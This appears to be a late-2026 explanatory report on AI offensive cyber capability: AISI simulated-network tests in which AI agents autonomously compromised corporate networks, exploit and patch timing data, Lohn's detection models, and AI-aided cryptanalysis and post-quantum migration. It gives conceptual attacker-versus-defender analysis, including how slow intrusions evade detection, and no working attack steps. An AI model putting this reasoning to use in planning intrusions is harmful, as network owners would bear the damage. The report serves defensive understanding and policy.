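Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, including one that takes an expert 12 hours. Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes five and a half doublings, or 26 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so this exaggerates the jump.)

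AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated leap or part of a faster trend. Its tasks had also become too easy to measure the leap, because measuring a time horizon requires tasks long enough that the model starts to fail. Zero Energy is a different kind of test, so its results can't be plotted on the same curve, but they favour the faster trend. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved it, came out only five months after a model first completed The Last Ones. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI had raised its forecasts throughout 2026, and progress still exceeded them.

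### Was an expert cheaper?

After the first Mythos Preview results, Bowley calculated in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply and more reliably. He estimated that the model cost $880 per attempt and, with three successes in ten attempts, about $2,900 per success. An expert charging $125 to $190 an hour would need 14 hours, cost $1,750 to $2,625 and succeed the first time. He also thought the expert would be at least as fast, since the model might need three or four ten-hour attempts.

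Bowley's estimate of $880 per attempt is probably too high. He started from $80 for an Opus 4.6 attempt, multiplied it by five for the higher price per token, and then more than doubled it because the later steps are harder and use more tokens. But AISI gave both models the same limit of 100 million tokens, so $400 is more likely, or about $1,300 per success. AISI's later estimate that an expert would need 20 hours raises the expert's cost to between $2,500 and $3,800. So the model was probably cheaper than the expert in April, although Bowley was right that it was unreliable. The later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, would have cost under $700 per success.

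His objection no longer holds for the newest models, at least on test networks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, and its $168 cost would pay for about an hour of Bowley's expert's time. But that figure leaves out obstacles a criminal would face. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, while OpenAI's public versions have them on, and a real attacker would first have to get into a network. Fixing only the subtle flaws would not stop most attackers, who, as Bowley also pointed out, still get in through deceptive emails, weak passwords and outdated software.

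### What a defender would change

The two early networks had no one defending them, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder who wants to stay hidden has to work more slowly or give up some routes. The experiments also gave the agents access to the network at the start, so they measured how far an intruder can spread but not how long it takes to get in.

Zero Energy removed only some of these limits. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to warnings. AISI had to turn off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest updates. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more internal access than intended, though they still had no passwords.

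If a security team had been defending against the attacks in the test, an attack would have succeeded only if it finished before the team found and removed the agent. A team that did so within five hours would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts. One that took 16 hours would have been too late for more than half of them.

AI agents can do some of the defending. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a defending agent running on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker from taking any of the 15 computers in a simulated military network. It didn't stop the attack in a company network, but it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of captured computers by 45%. If a defender could slow GPT-6.2 Astra as much, the median attack on Zero Energy would take 46 hours, long enough for a human team to come in the next morning and respond. But no one has published such a test with the Astra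 models.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", so GPT-6 Astra still seems unable to compromise the best-protected systems.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported, and a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

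Both cautions seem right, and many companies are less secure than the simulated one. Haigh thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to match the Astra models in 2027, and advises companies to fix security flaws within hours instead of days.

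## The race between exploiting and fixing software flaws

Few organisations can follow Haigh's advice to fix security flaws within hours. Once someone discovers a flaw in a program, the organisations that use the program need to install a fix before an attacker uses the flaw to break in. Fixing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, the developers have to write, test and release a patch, and every organisation then has to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still do much of the later work.

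A patch also helps attackers. They can compare the program before and after the patch to see what the developers changed, then work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Releasing a fix therefore starts a new race, in which each organisation tries to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

### Minus seven days

Time-to-exploit is the number of days between a flaw's patch or disclosure and its first known use in an attack. The best-known estimates come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. The blogger xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, collected the series:

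| Period | Time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days |

A negative number means the attack came before the patch. A flaw that attackers use before the developers know about it is called a zero-day, because the developers have had zero days to fix it.

The average can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first use four flaws 1, 2, 4 and 8 days after the patch, and a fifth flaw 50 days before it. The average is −7 days, although defenders had some time to install four of the five patches. If the attacks on the fifth flaw had begun 20 days before the patch instead of 50, the average would be −1. In this example, one patient spy accounts for the whole difference between Mandiant's figures for 2024 and 2025. (xm4ch1ne calls the figures medians, which would mean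 that at least half the flaws came under attack before a patch existed. But Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary, calls the −7 an estimated mean.)

The series covers only flaws with a known attack, a small minority. xm4ch1ne's description suggests that it groups flaws by the year of disclosure. If so, it makes recent years look somewhat worse than they were, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 that attackers first use in 2027 isn't in the 2025 average yet.

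Most of the fall in time-to-exploit came too early for AI to have caused it. The average had dropped to 5 days by 2023, and even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made very little progress on AISI's first test network. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Spies increasingly use zero-days against routers and other network-edge equipment, which usually lacks monitoring software. A larger share of zero-days lowers the average time-to-exploit even if nobody writes attacks any faster.

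The share of exploited flaws that are zero-days may now be falling, which would push Mandiant's average back up. Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). If both counts cover the same flaws, the share of zero-days fell from about 76% to 61%. But Google suspects that attackers are using AI to turn patches into attacks more quickly, so Mandiant's average could improve while the danger from unpatched software grows.

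Other firms measure attackers' speed differently. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures the time from publication to the first known attack. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) cites an adviser at a third firm, Recorded Future, who gave an average in hours.

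| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | −1 day | −7 days |
| Recorded Future, average | 3 days | 1 day |
| Rapid7, median | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| VulnCheck, median | 120 days | 80 days |

All four figures fell, so attackers are probably getting faster. But the latest values range from minus a week to almost three months, so a single figure means little without its definition. VulnCheck's figure is so long partly because its catalogue includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use. VulnCheck also found that the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in early 2026.

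### Installing the fix

Defenders fix flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 43 days to install a patch, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The more than 13,000 organisations in the study had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. Even the best-run programmes left 60% to 70% of such flaws open after a week.

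Some evidence points to faster repairs. Clients of the testing firm Synack cut their average repair time from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Companies that pay for such tests are probably more diligent than most, but their improvement suggests that the delay depends partly on effort.

An organisation can usually gain more by speeding up its own repairs than it loses when attackers speed up. If attackers start using a flaw five days after it is published and an organisation installs the patch after 43 days, the organisation is exposed for 38 days. Halving the attackers' time would add 2.5 days to that exposure, while halving the repair time would cut it by 21.5 days.

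Patching still helps when the time-to-exploit is negative, because the first attack usually reaches only some of the possible victims. An AI agent built by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reported that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. An organisation that patched on the fifth day was too late for the first group but may have kept out some of the others.

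Some flaws are never patched. In 2026 VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigerators. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for it in March, so a supermarket can only take the device off the public internet and replace it. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US database, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

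### A hundred thousand flaws

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that need fixing. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI, but some of it comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old records (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). In June, forecasters expected a total of about 66,000 for the year.

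By VulnCheck's count, attackers use only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and this share has stayed roughly constant during 2026. Because the total is growing, a constant share still means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and Clubic reports 1,363 for the year to mid-November. If the two figures are comparable, the rate rose from about 80 a month in the first half to nearly 200 a month since then.

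Other catalogues differ, presumably because they require different evidence of an attack. Google found that attackers had used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and the US government's list showed no rise by July. Attackers don't seem to favour flaws found by AI. VulnCheck knew of 1,061 such flaws in the first half of the year, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%.

A newly recorded flaw is usually an old mistake that someone has only just found. If the developers find it first, attackers lose a possible zero-day. Google fixed 433 flaws in a Chrome update in July, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Its own staff had found 401 of the 433. Most people benefit because their browsers install such updates automatically. Large updates are harder on an organisation that has to test hundreds of patches by hand while attackers study the same patches.

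An organisation doesn't have to rush to fix every flaw. In 2026 about 316 new flaws a day have entered the public records, while VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws has grown by about four a day. The US cybersecurity agency therefore dropped its fixed repair deadlines in June. It now tells organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines that anyone can reach over the internet. This is sensible, but a flaw enters the first group only after someone has used it in an attack.

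### The repair backlog

Anthropic's public records show a backlog in checking and patching software flaws. Its Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, uses Claude models to search for security flaws, including in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source programs, according to the project's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

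A ledger on the same site lists only 217 flaws as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the figure of 217 and says the result looks like "a staggering failure". But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the 217 are only part of the 629. The dashboard is probably the better measure because it counts every patch that maintainers release after a report, even if they never reply to Anthropic. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement.

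The estimated time to clear the backlog depends heavily on which count of fixes is used. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. Maintainers therefore released about 208 in two months. At that rate, patching the 4,458 reported flaws that still lack a patch would take more than three and a half years. The ledger added only 15 fixes in the same two months, and at that rate the backlog would take 54 years to clear. Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws in the ledger more than doubled.

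Both estimates are too pessimistic, because many of the reports are new and many don't need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies find in their own software. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, fixed 271 AI-found flaws for one release of its Firefox browser.

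Even so, the backlog shows the limit that Amdahl's law predicts. If finding a flaw once took 20 days and checking it, fixing it and installing the fix took another 80, instant discovery makes the whole process only 1.25 times faster. Anthropic says the speed of human review determines how fast it reports flaws. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Since October, curl has accepted reports of minor and medium flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

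AI can both find software flaws and write patches for them, but defenders need those patches to be reliable. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists this need among the attackers' advantages. A bad patch can stop a hospital's computers, while a failed attack does the attacker little harm. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence.

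### Detection against speed

With so many flaws unfixed, defenders have to assume that some intruders will get in. They put several defences between an intruder and anything valuable, such as passwords, restricted permissions and monitoring software, and try to catch the intruder on the way. A mathematical model by Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, shows how well this can work:

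L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N

L is the chance that at least one attack succeeds, N is the number of independent attacks, and n is the number of defences each attack must pass. τ (tau) is the time an intruder needs to pass one defence, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which the defender detects intruders. Their product, λτ, is the defensive speed advantage. If a defender detects an intruder once an hour on average and each defence takes an hour to pass, λτ is 1.

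The chance of passing one defence unnoticed is e^(−λτ), or 37% when λτ is 1. The chance of passing all n defences unnoticed is e^(−λτn), or about one in 500 million for 20 defences with the same λτ. The rest of the formula gives the chance that at least one of N attacks gets through all n unnoticed. The table starts from a million attacks and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | λτ | Defences | Attacks | Chance of a breach |
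|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 20 | 1 million | 0.2% |
| A thousand times as many attacks | 1 | 20 | 1 billion | 87% |
| Attackers twice as fast | 0.5 | 20 | 1 million | almost 100% |
| Attackers twice as fast, twice the defences | 0.5 | 40 | 1 million | 0.2% |

Doubling the attackers' speed does as much damage here as multiplying the number of attacks by 22,000. Doubling the rate of detection would cancel out the attackers' extra speed, without any new defences.

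If both sides become a thousand times faster, λτ stays at 1. Absolute speed still matters a little, because faster attackers can make more attempts in the same time. A thousand times as many attempts would raise the chance of a breach to 87%, but seven extra defences would bring it back to about 0.2%. Relative speed matters much more than absolute speed, as long as the defences are independent and detection keeps up.

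Real defenders are often far from the starting point in the table. Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. If detection follows Lohn's formula at that rate, an intruder who needs 15.4 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy test network, would finish unnoticed about 97% of the time. To match the 20 defences in Lohn's example, the defender would have to cut the median from 14 days to about half an hour. Even keeping a single attack's chance of success to 1% would require a median detection time of a little over two hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because Mandiant's figure leaves out intruders whom defenders stopped at once and includes spies who took care to hide.

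### Defences that fail together

Lohn's formula multiplies the chances of passing each defence, which is correct only if the defences are independent, and often they aren't. An administrator's stolen password may get an intruder past several defences, and a flaw in an operating system may let an intruder switch off all its security software. If the 20 defences in the example are really ten pairs, and the same trick gets past both defences in a pair, an intruder spends only half as long getting through. A breach is then almost certain, as it would be if the attackers had become twice as fast.

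A way to bypass every defence at once is even worse. If there is a 1% chance that some attacker knows one, the chance of a breach is at least 1%, five times the risk in Lohn's starting case, however many defences the organisation adds. An organisation may therefore gain more from removing one shared weakness than from buying another ten security products.

The attacks may not be independent either, which would help the defender. A million copies of one AI model are likely to try many of the same tricks, so if the first thousand fail, most of the others may fail too. Lohn makes this point about today's computer worms, whose copies either all succeed against a given target or all fail. He expects AI to make attacks more varied, but by how much is an open question.

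### Attackers who learn

In the first model, an intruder who fails starts again with no new knowledge. Lohn's second model lets intruders remember what worked:

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^A

Here p is the chance that one attempt breaks a defence, u is the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed, and A is the number of attackers (Lohn writes this as N with a subscript A). Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices and repairs everything.

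Learning greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose there are 15 defences and each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking one. An attacker who doesn't learn has to break all 15 in a row, which would take about 3 × 10^19 tries, while one who learns fails an average of 285 times before getting through. The defender can then stop the attacker only by noticing one of these attempts in time. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is slightly less than 5%.

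Time does not appear in this formula, so an attacker gains nothing from making the same attempts faster, but does gain from needing fewer of them. If better AI raised the chance of breaking a defence from 5% to 10% per attempt, a breach would be almost certain, while doubling the number of attackers would raise the risk only to about 9%. Skill may therefore matter more than speed for an attacker who can learn. Doubling the number of defences would cut the risk to about two in 100 million.

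Two of Lohn's assumptions seem to favour defenders too much. He assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. That makes sense for rival gangs, but one operator with a thousand AI agents would have good reason to let them share. He also assumes that the defender repairs every broken defence on detecting an attack. An administrator can reset a password in minutes, but a new patch may take weeks to write and install. A repair made after one attack also blocks everyone else who was using the same flaw, and Lohn leaves out this advantage for defenders.

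### When slower is better

Defenders can also raise λτ by making attacks take longer. They can require a person to approve risky actions, limit how fast anyone can copy files, or lock an account after several wrong passwords. If attackers now pass each defence in half an hour instead of an hour, an extra half-hour wait at each one returns λτ to 1. Attackers already face other delays, such as the time it takes to encrypt a hard disk, which AI does not shorten, and the wait for someone to open a deceptive email.

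Delays also slow down honest users. A five-minute delay on something that 1,000 employees each do once a day wastes about 83 working hours daily. Delays therefore suit rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting backups. Mandiant found that ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand payment, increasingly destroy the backups first. A day's wait before backups are deleted would inconvenience few people and could give the defender time to notice.

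Attackers sometimes move slowly because an intruder who does less each hour is harder to notice. The first model leaves this out. It treats the rate of detection as fixed, so slowing down only gives the defender more time. But if working at half speed makes detection in any given hour only a quarter as likely, λτ falls by half. Doubling the intruder's speed without changing the hourly chance of detection would have the same effect.

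Mandiant's cases include both criminal gangs that move quickly and spies who stay hidden for months. In 2022 a gang that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to a second gang. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first gang increasingly installs the second gang's tools during the break-in. Spies went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and those who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they notice a 122-day intrusion, they have lost the record of its first month, which held the best evidence of how the spies got in.

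## Breaking encryption and replacing it in time

Developers can usually patch an ordinary software flaw within weeks, but a weakness in encryption takes years to remove because the same few methods protect bank transfers, military messages and software updates for many devices. Governments and companies therefore compare the time they need to replace their encryption with the time until someone can break it. In late 2026, unreleased AI models found weaknesses in encryption now in use, and American and British officials called for faster replacement.

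Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line. It relies on a calculation that is quick to do but takes far too long to reverse. In RSA, the best-known kind, that calculation is multiplication. A computer can multiply two 309-digit prime numbers in an instant, and anyone may use the 617-digit product to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the two primes, and no published method can recover them from the product in a useful time. The product has 2,048 binary digits, hence the name RSA-2048. According to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*, conventional computers would need trillions of years to crack modern encryption.

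In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer reportedly factored an 896-bit number with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026). By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work.

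An attacker who can't decrypt a message today can still copy it and decrypt it when that becomes possible. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends customers' passport and face images to another company for checking. Someone who records that traffic now may be able to read it in ten years, and customers can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Better encryption protects only what the bank sends after adopting it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

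### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this problem into a simple test. A defender is already late if

X + Y > Z

X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and Z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 15 years, needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and faces an attacker who will be able to break the current encryption in 12. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 20, but the attacker can read it in year 12, eight years too early. Any other record the attacker copied in the past three years, or copies before the switch, will also become readable while it must still be secret. Switching immediately would not protect the records already copied, but it would reduce the exposure from eight years of traffic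 to three.

For digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software, X is usually close to zero because an attacker can do no harm until they can forge one. The defender only has to finish replacing the old signature method before then. The exception is a device with a built-in key for checking software updates that nobody can change. The old method has to stay secure for as long as that device is in service.

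Z is by far the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. Mosca gives a 10% chance that a quantum computer will break today's encryption within five years and about a 30% chance within ten, according to The International Risk Podcast's *Not If, But When*. By those odds, an organisation whose X and Y add up to ten years has about a 30% chance of already being late, and the hospital, at 20 years, has a higher chance.

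### From machine size to attack time

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine hundreds or more into one reliable "logical" qubit. The number of physical qubits determines how large a machine an attacker has to build.

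Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Six years later, Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut this to less than a million qubits running for less than a week. His calculation needs 1,280 logical qubits that mostly sit idle, and he found a compact way to store them, at 430 physical qubits each. Another 131 are in active use and need 1,352 each, and the part of the machine that does the arithmetic takes up 170,352. That makes

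1,280 × 430 + 131 × 1,352 + 170,352 = 897,864 qubits

One run takes 12.07 hours, the attacker needs about 9.2 runs, and 93.3% of runs finish without an error that spoils them:

12.07 × 9.2 / 0.933 = 119 hours, or just under five days

Gidney rounds these up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack.

Both papers assume the same hardware, with one error in every 1,000 operations and a basic cycle of one microsecond, so the improvement came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. The 2025 machine is less than a twentieth of the size of the 2019 one, but most of the reduction in size comes from running the machine for longer. Total use fell by only a third, from 160 million qubit-hours to 107 million.

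Running a smaller machine for longer won't help an attacker if the numbers don't fit into it. In 2024 three French researchers found a way to fit them into a sixth of the logical qubits, but their method needed 2 trillion basic operations instead of 3 billion. Gidney reduced that to 6.5 billion.

An attacker can also use more machines to break a key faster. The runs don't depend on one another, so ten of Gidney's machines could break one key in about half a day. A single machine could break only about 73 keys a year. Many web connections use a new key every time, so a spy agency with a large archive of stolen traffic would have to choose what to read.

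Elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures Bitcoin payments and much else, would be faster to break. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) cites an estimate by Google researchers, published in March 2026 in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies*, that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million qubits could break a common version in minutes.

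Newer designs for breaking RSA-2048 need far fewer qubits than Gidney's. Pinnacle would use fewer than 100,000 and take nearly a month. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) describes a design that would use 22,593 qubits and take 3.14 days. Its cat qubits resist one of the two main types of error. The paper also cites a 2021 design that would use even fewer qubits and a separate quantum memory, but take half a year.

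| Design | Qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Design with quantum memory, 2021 | 13,436 | 177 days |
| Gidney, 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Designs with fewer qubits may be harder to build. Pinnacle, for instance, connects each qubit to ten others instead of four. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that Pinnacle's error correction hasn't been simulated extensively, and considers a simpler machine with half a million qubits the likelier route to breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Gidney saw no way to cut his own qubit estimate tenfold without changing his hardware assumptions, and the later designs change them.

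AI now contributes to these estimates. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), a Beijing company and physicists at Tsinghua University used language models to search for more efficient ways to arrange the calculation, and cut the number of basic operations by up to 78.6% compared with Gidney's design. If the running time fell in proportion, it would drop from Gidney's five days to about one, although the real saving also depends on the hardware.

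Nobody has built any of these machines. In Elektroniktidningen's *AI kan påskynda kvanthotet*, Shahar Tal of the security firm Check Point says that AI speeds up the mathematics but not the development of quantum hardware. That is mostly right, but better mathematics also reduces the size of the machine needed, which brings the date forward even if hardware development doesn't speed up.

### What AI found, and what it didn't break

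The replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are called post-quantum because they should resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions or more.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected systems in use, but HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack and that two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it was correct.

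On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. One described a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. It is common in mathematics for a method to be faster only on large problems. For example, if one method takes 2^n steps and another takes n^20, the second is over 100 trillion times faster when n is 200 but far slower when n is 50. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that, at real key sizes, its method is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist".

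A new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reached the same conclusion. It estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take at least 10^301 quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), independent researchers said the attack would require a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

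The panel still expects the attack to improve. Anthropic said it had become less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. The panel advised organisations to keep switching to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would break RSA. It also suggested combining methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

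Governments were worried about a separate discovery. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already confirmed a new and valid discovery but said there was "no immediate danger", as heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reported.

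The NSA used stronger language, calling the recent discoveries a "significant threat", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. An Axios report, relayed by the Turkish article *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, may explain the difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reportedly told the government that they could not yet break existing encryption but might be close to doing so with enough computing power.

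OpenAI and Anthropic didn't say whether exploiting the weaknesses would require a quantum computer. If it wouldn't, a break could come before quantum hardware is ready, and Mosca's odds, which concern quantum computers, would be too optimistic. Outsiders can follow the progress of quantum hardware to some extent, but a mathematical discovery can shorten Z overnight without anyone else knowing.

### The timetable for replacement

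On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up the switch immediately. It told them to list everywhere they use the old methods, stop buying equipment that can't run the new ones, and make sure they can change methods again later. The next day NIST promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards, but it hasn't set one.

The existing deadlines vary widely. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the deadlines for US national security systems, and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives those for other federal agencies. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* gives the British dates, which are advisory.

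| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 2027 |
| US national security systems | Retire equipment that can't switch | By 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |
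| British organisations | High-priority systems | 2031 |
| British organisations | Everything | 2035 |

Google wants the world to be ready by 2029, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Semafor that this "would be wise". Britain kept its dates after the lattice papers. But after the NSA's warning, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said organisations with sensitive data should move faster, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

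Even if everyone meets the deadline, files sent before it can remain at risk for years afterward. If a US agency sends a file under the old encryption in December 2030 and the file must stay secret for ten years, that encryption has to hold until the end of 2040. This is why replacing key exchange, which protects secrets, comes before replacing signatures. Key exchange is also easier to replace. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, found that 73% of the human traffic reaching it already had post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

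Signatures will take longer to replace. Post-quantum signatures are larger, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that today's internet protocols were designed on the assumption that signatures take up little space. He had planned to recommend taking time to adapt the protocols, but changed his mind because a 2029 deadline doesn't leave enough time. Hardware will take even longer. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA warns that the keys built into some devices may be impossible to update, in which case the owners will have to buy new devices.

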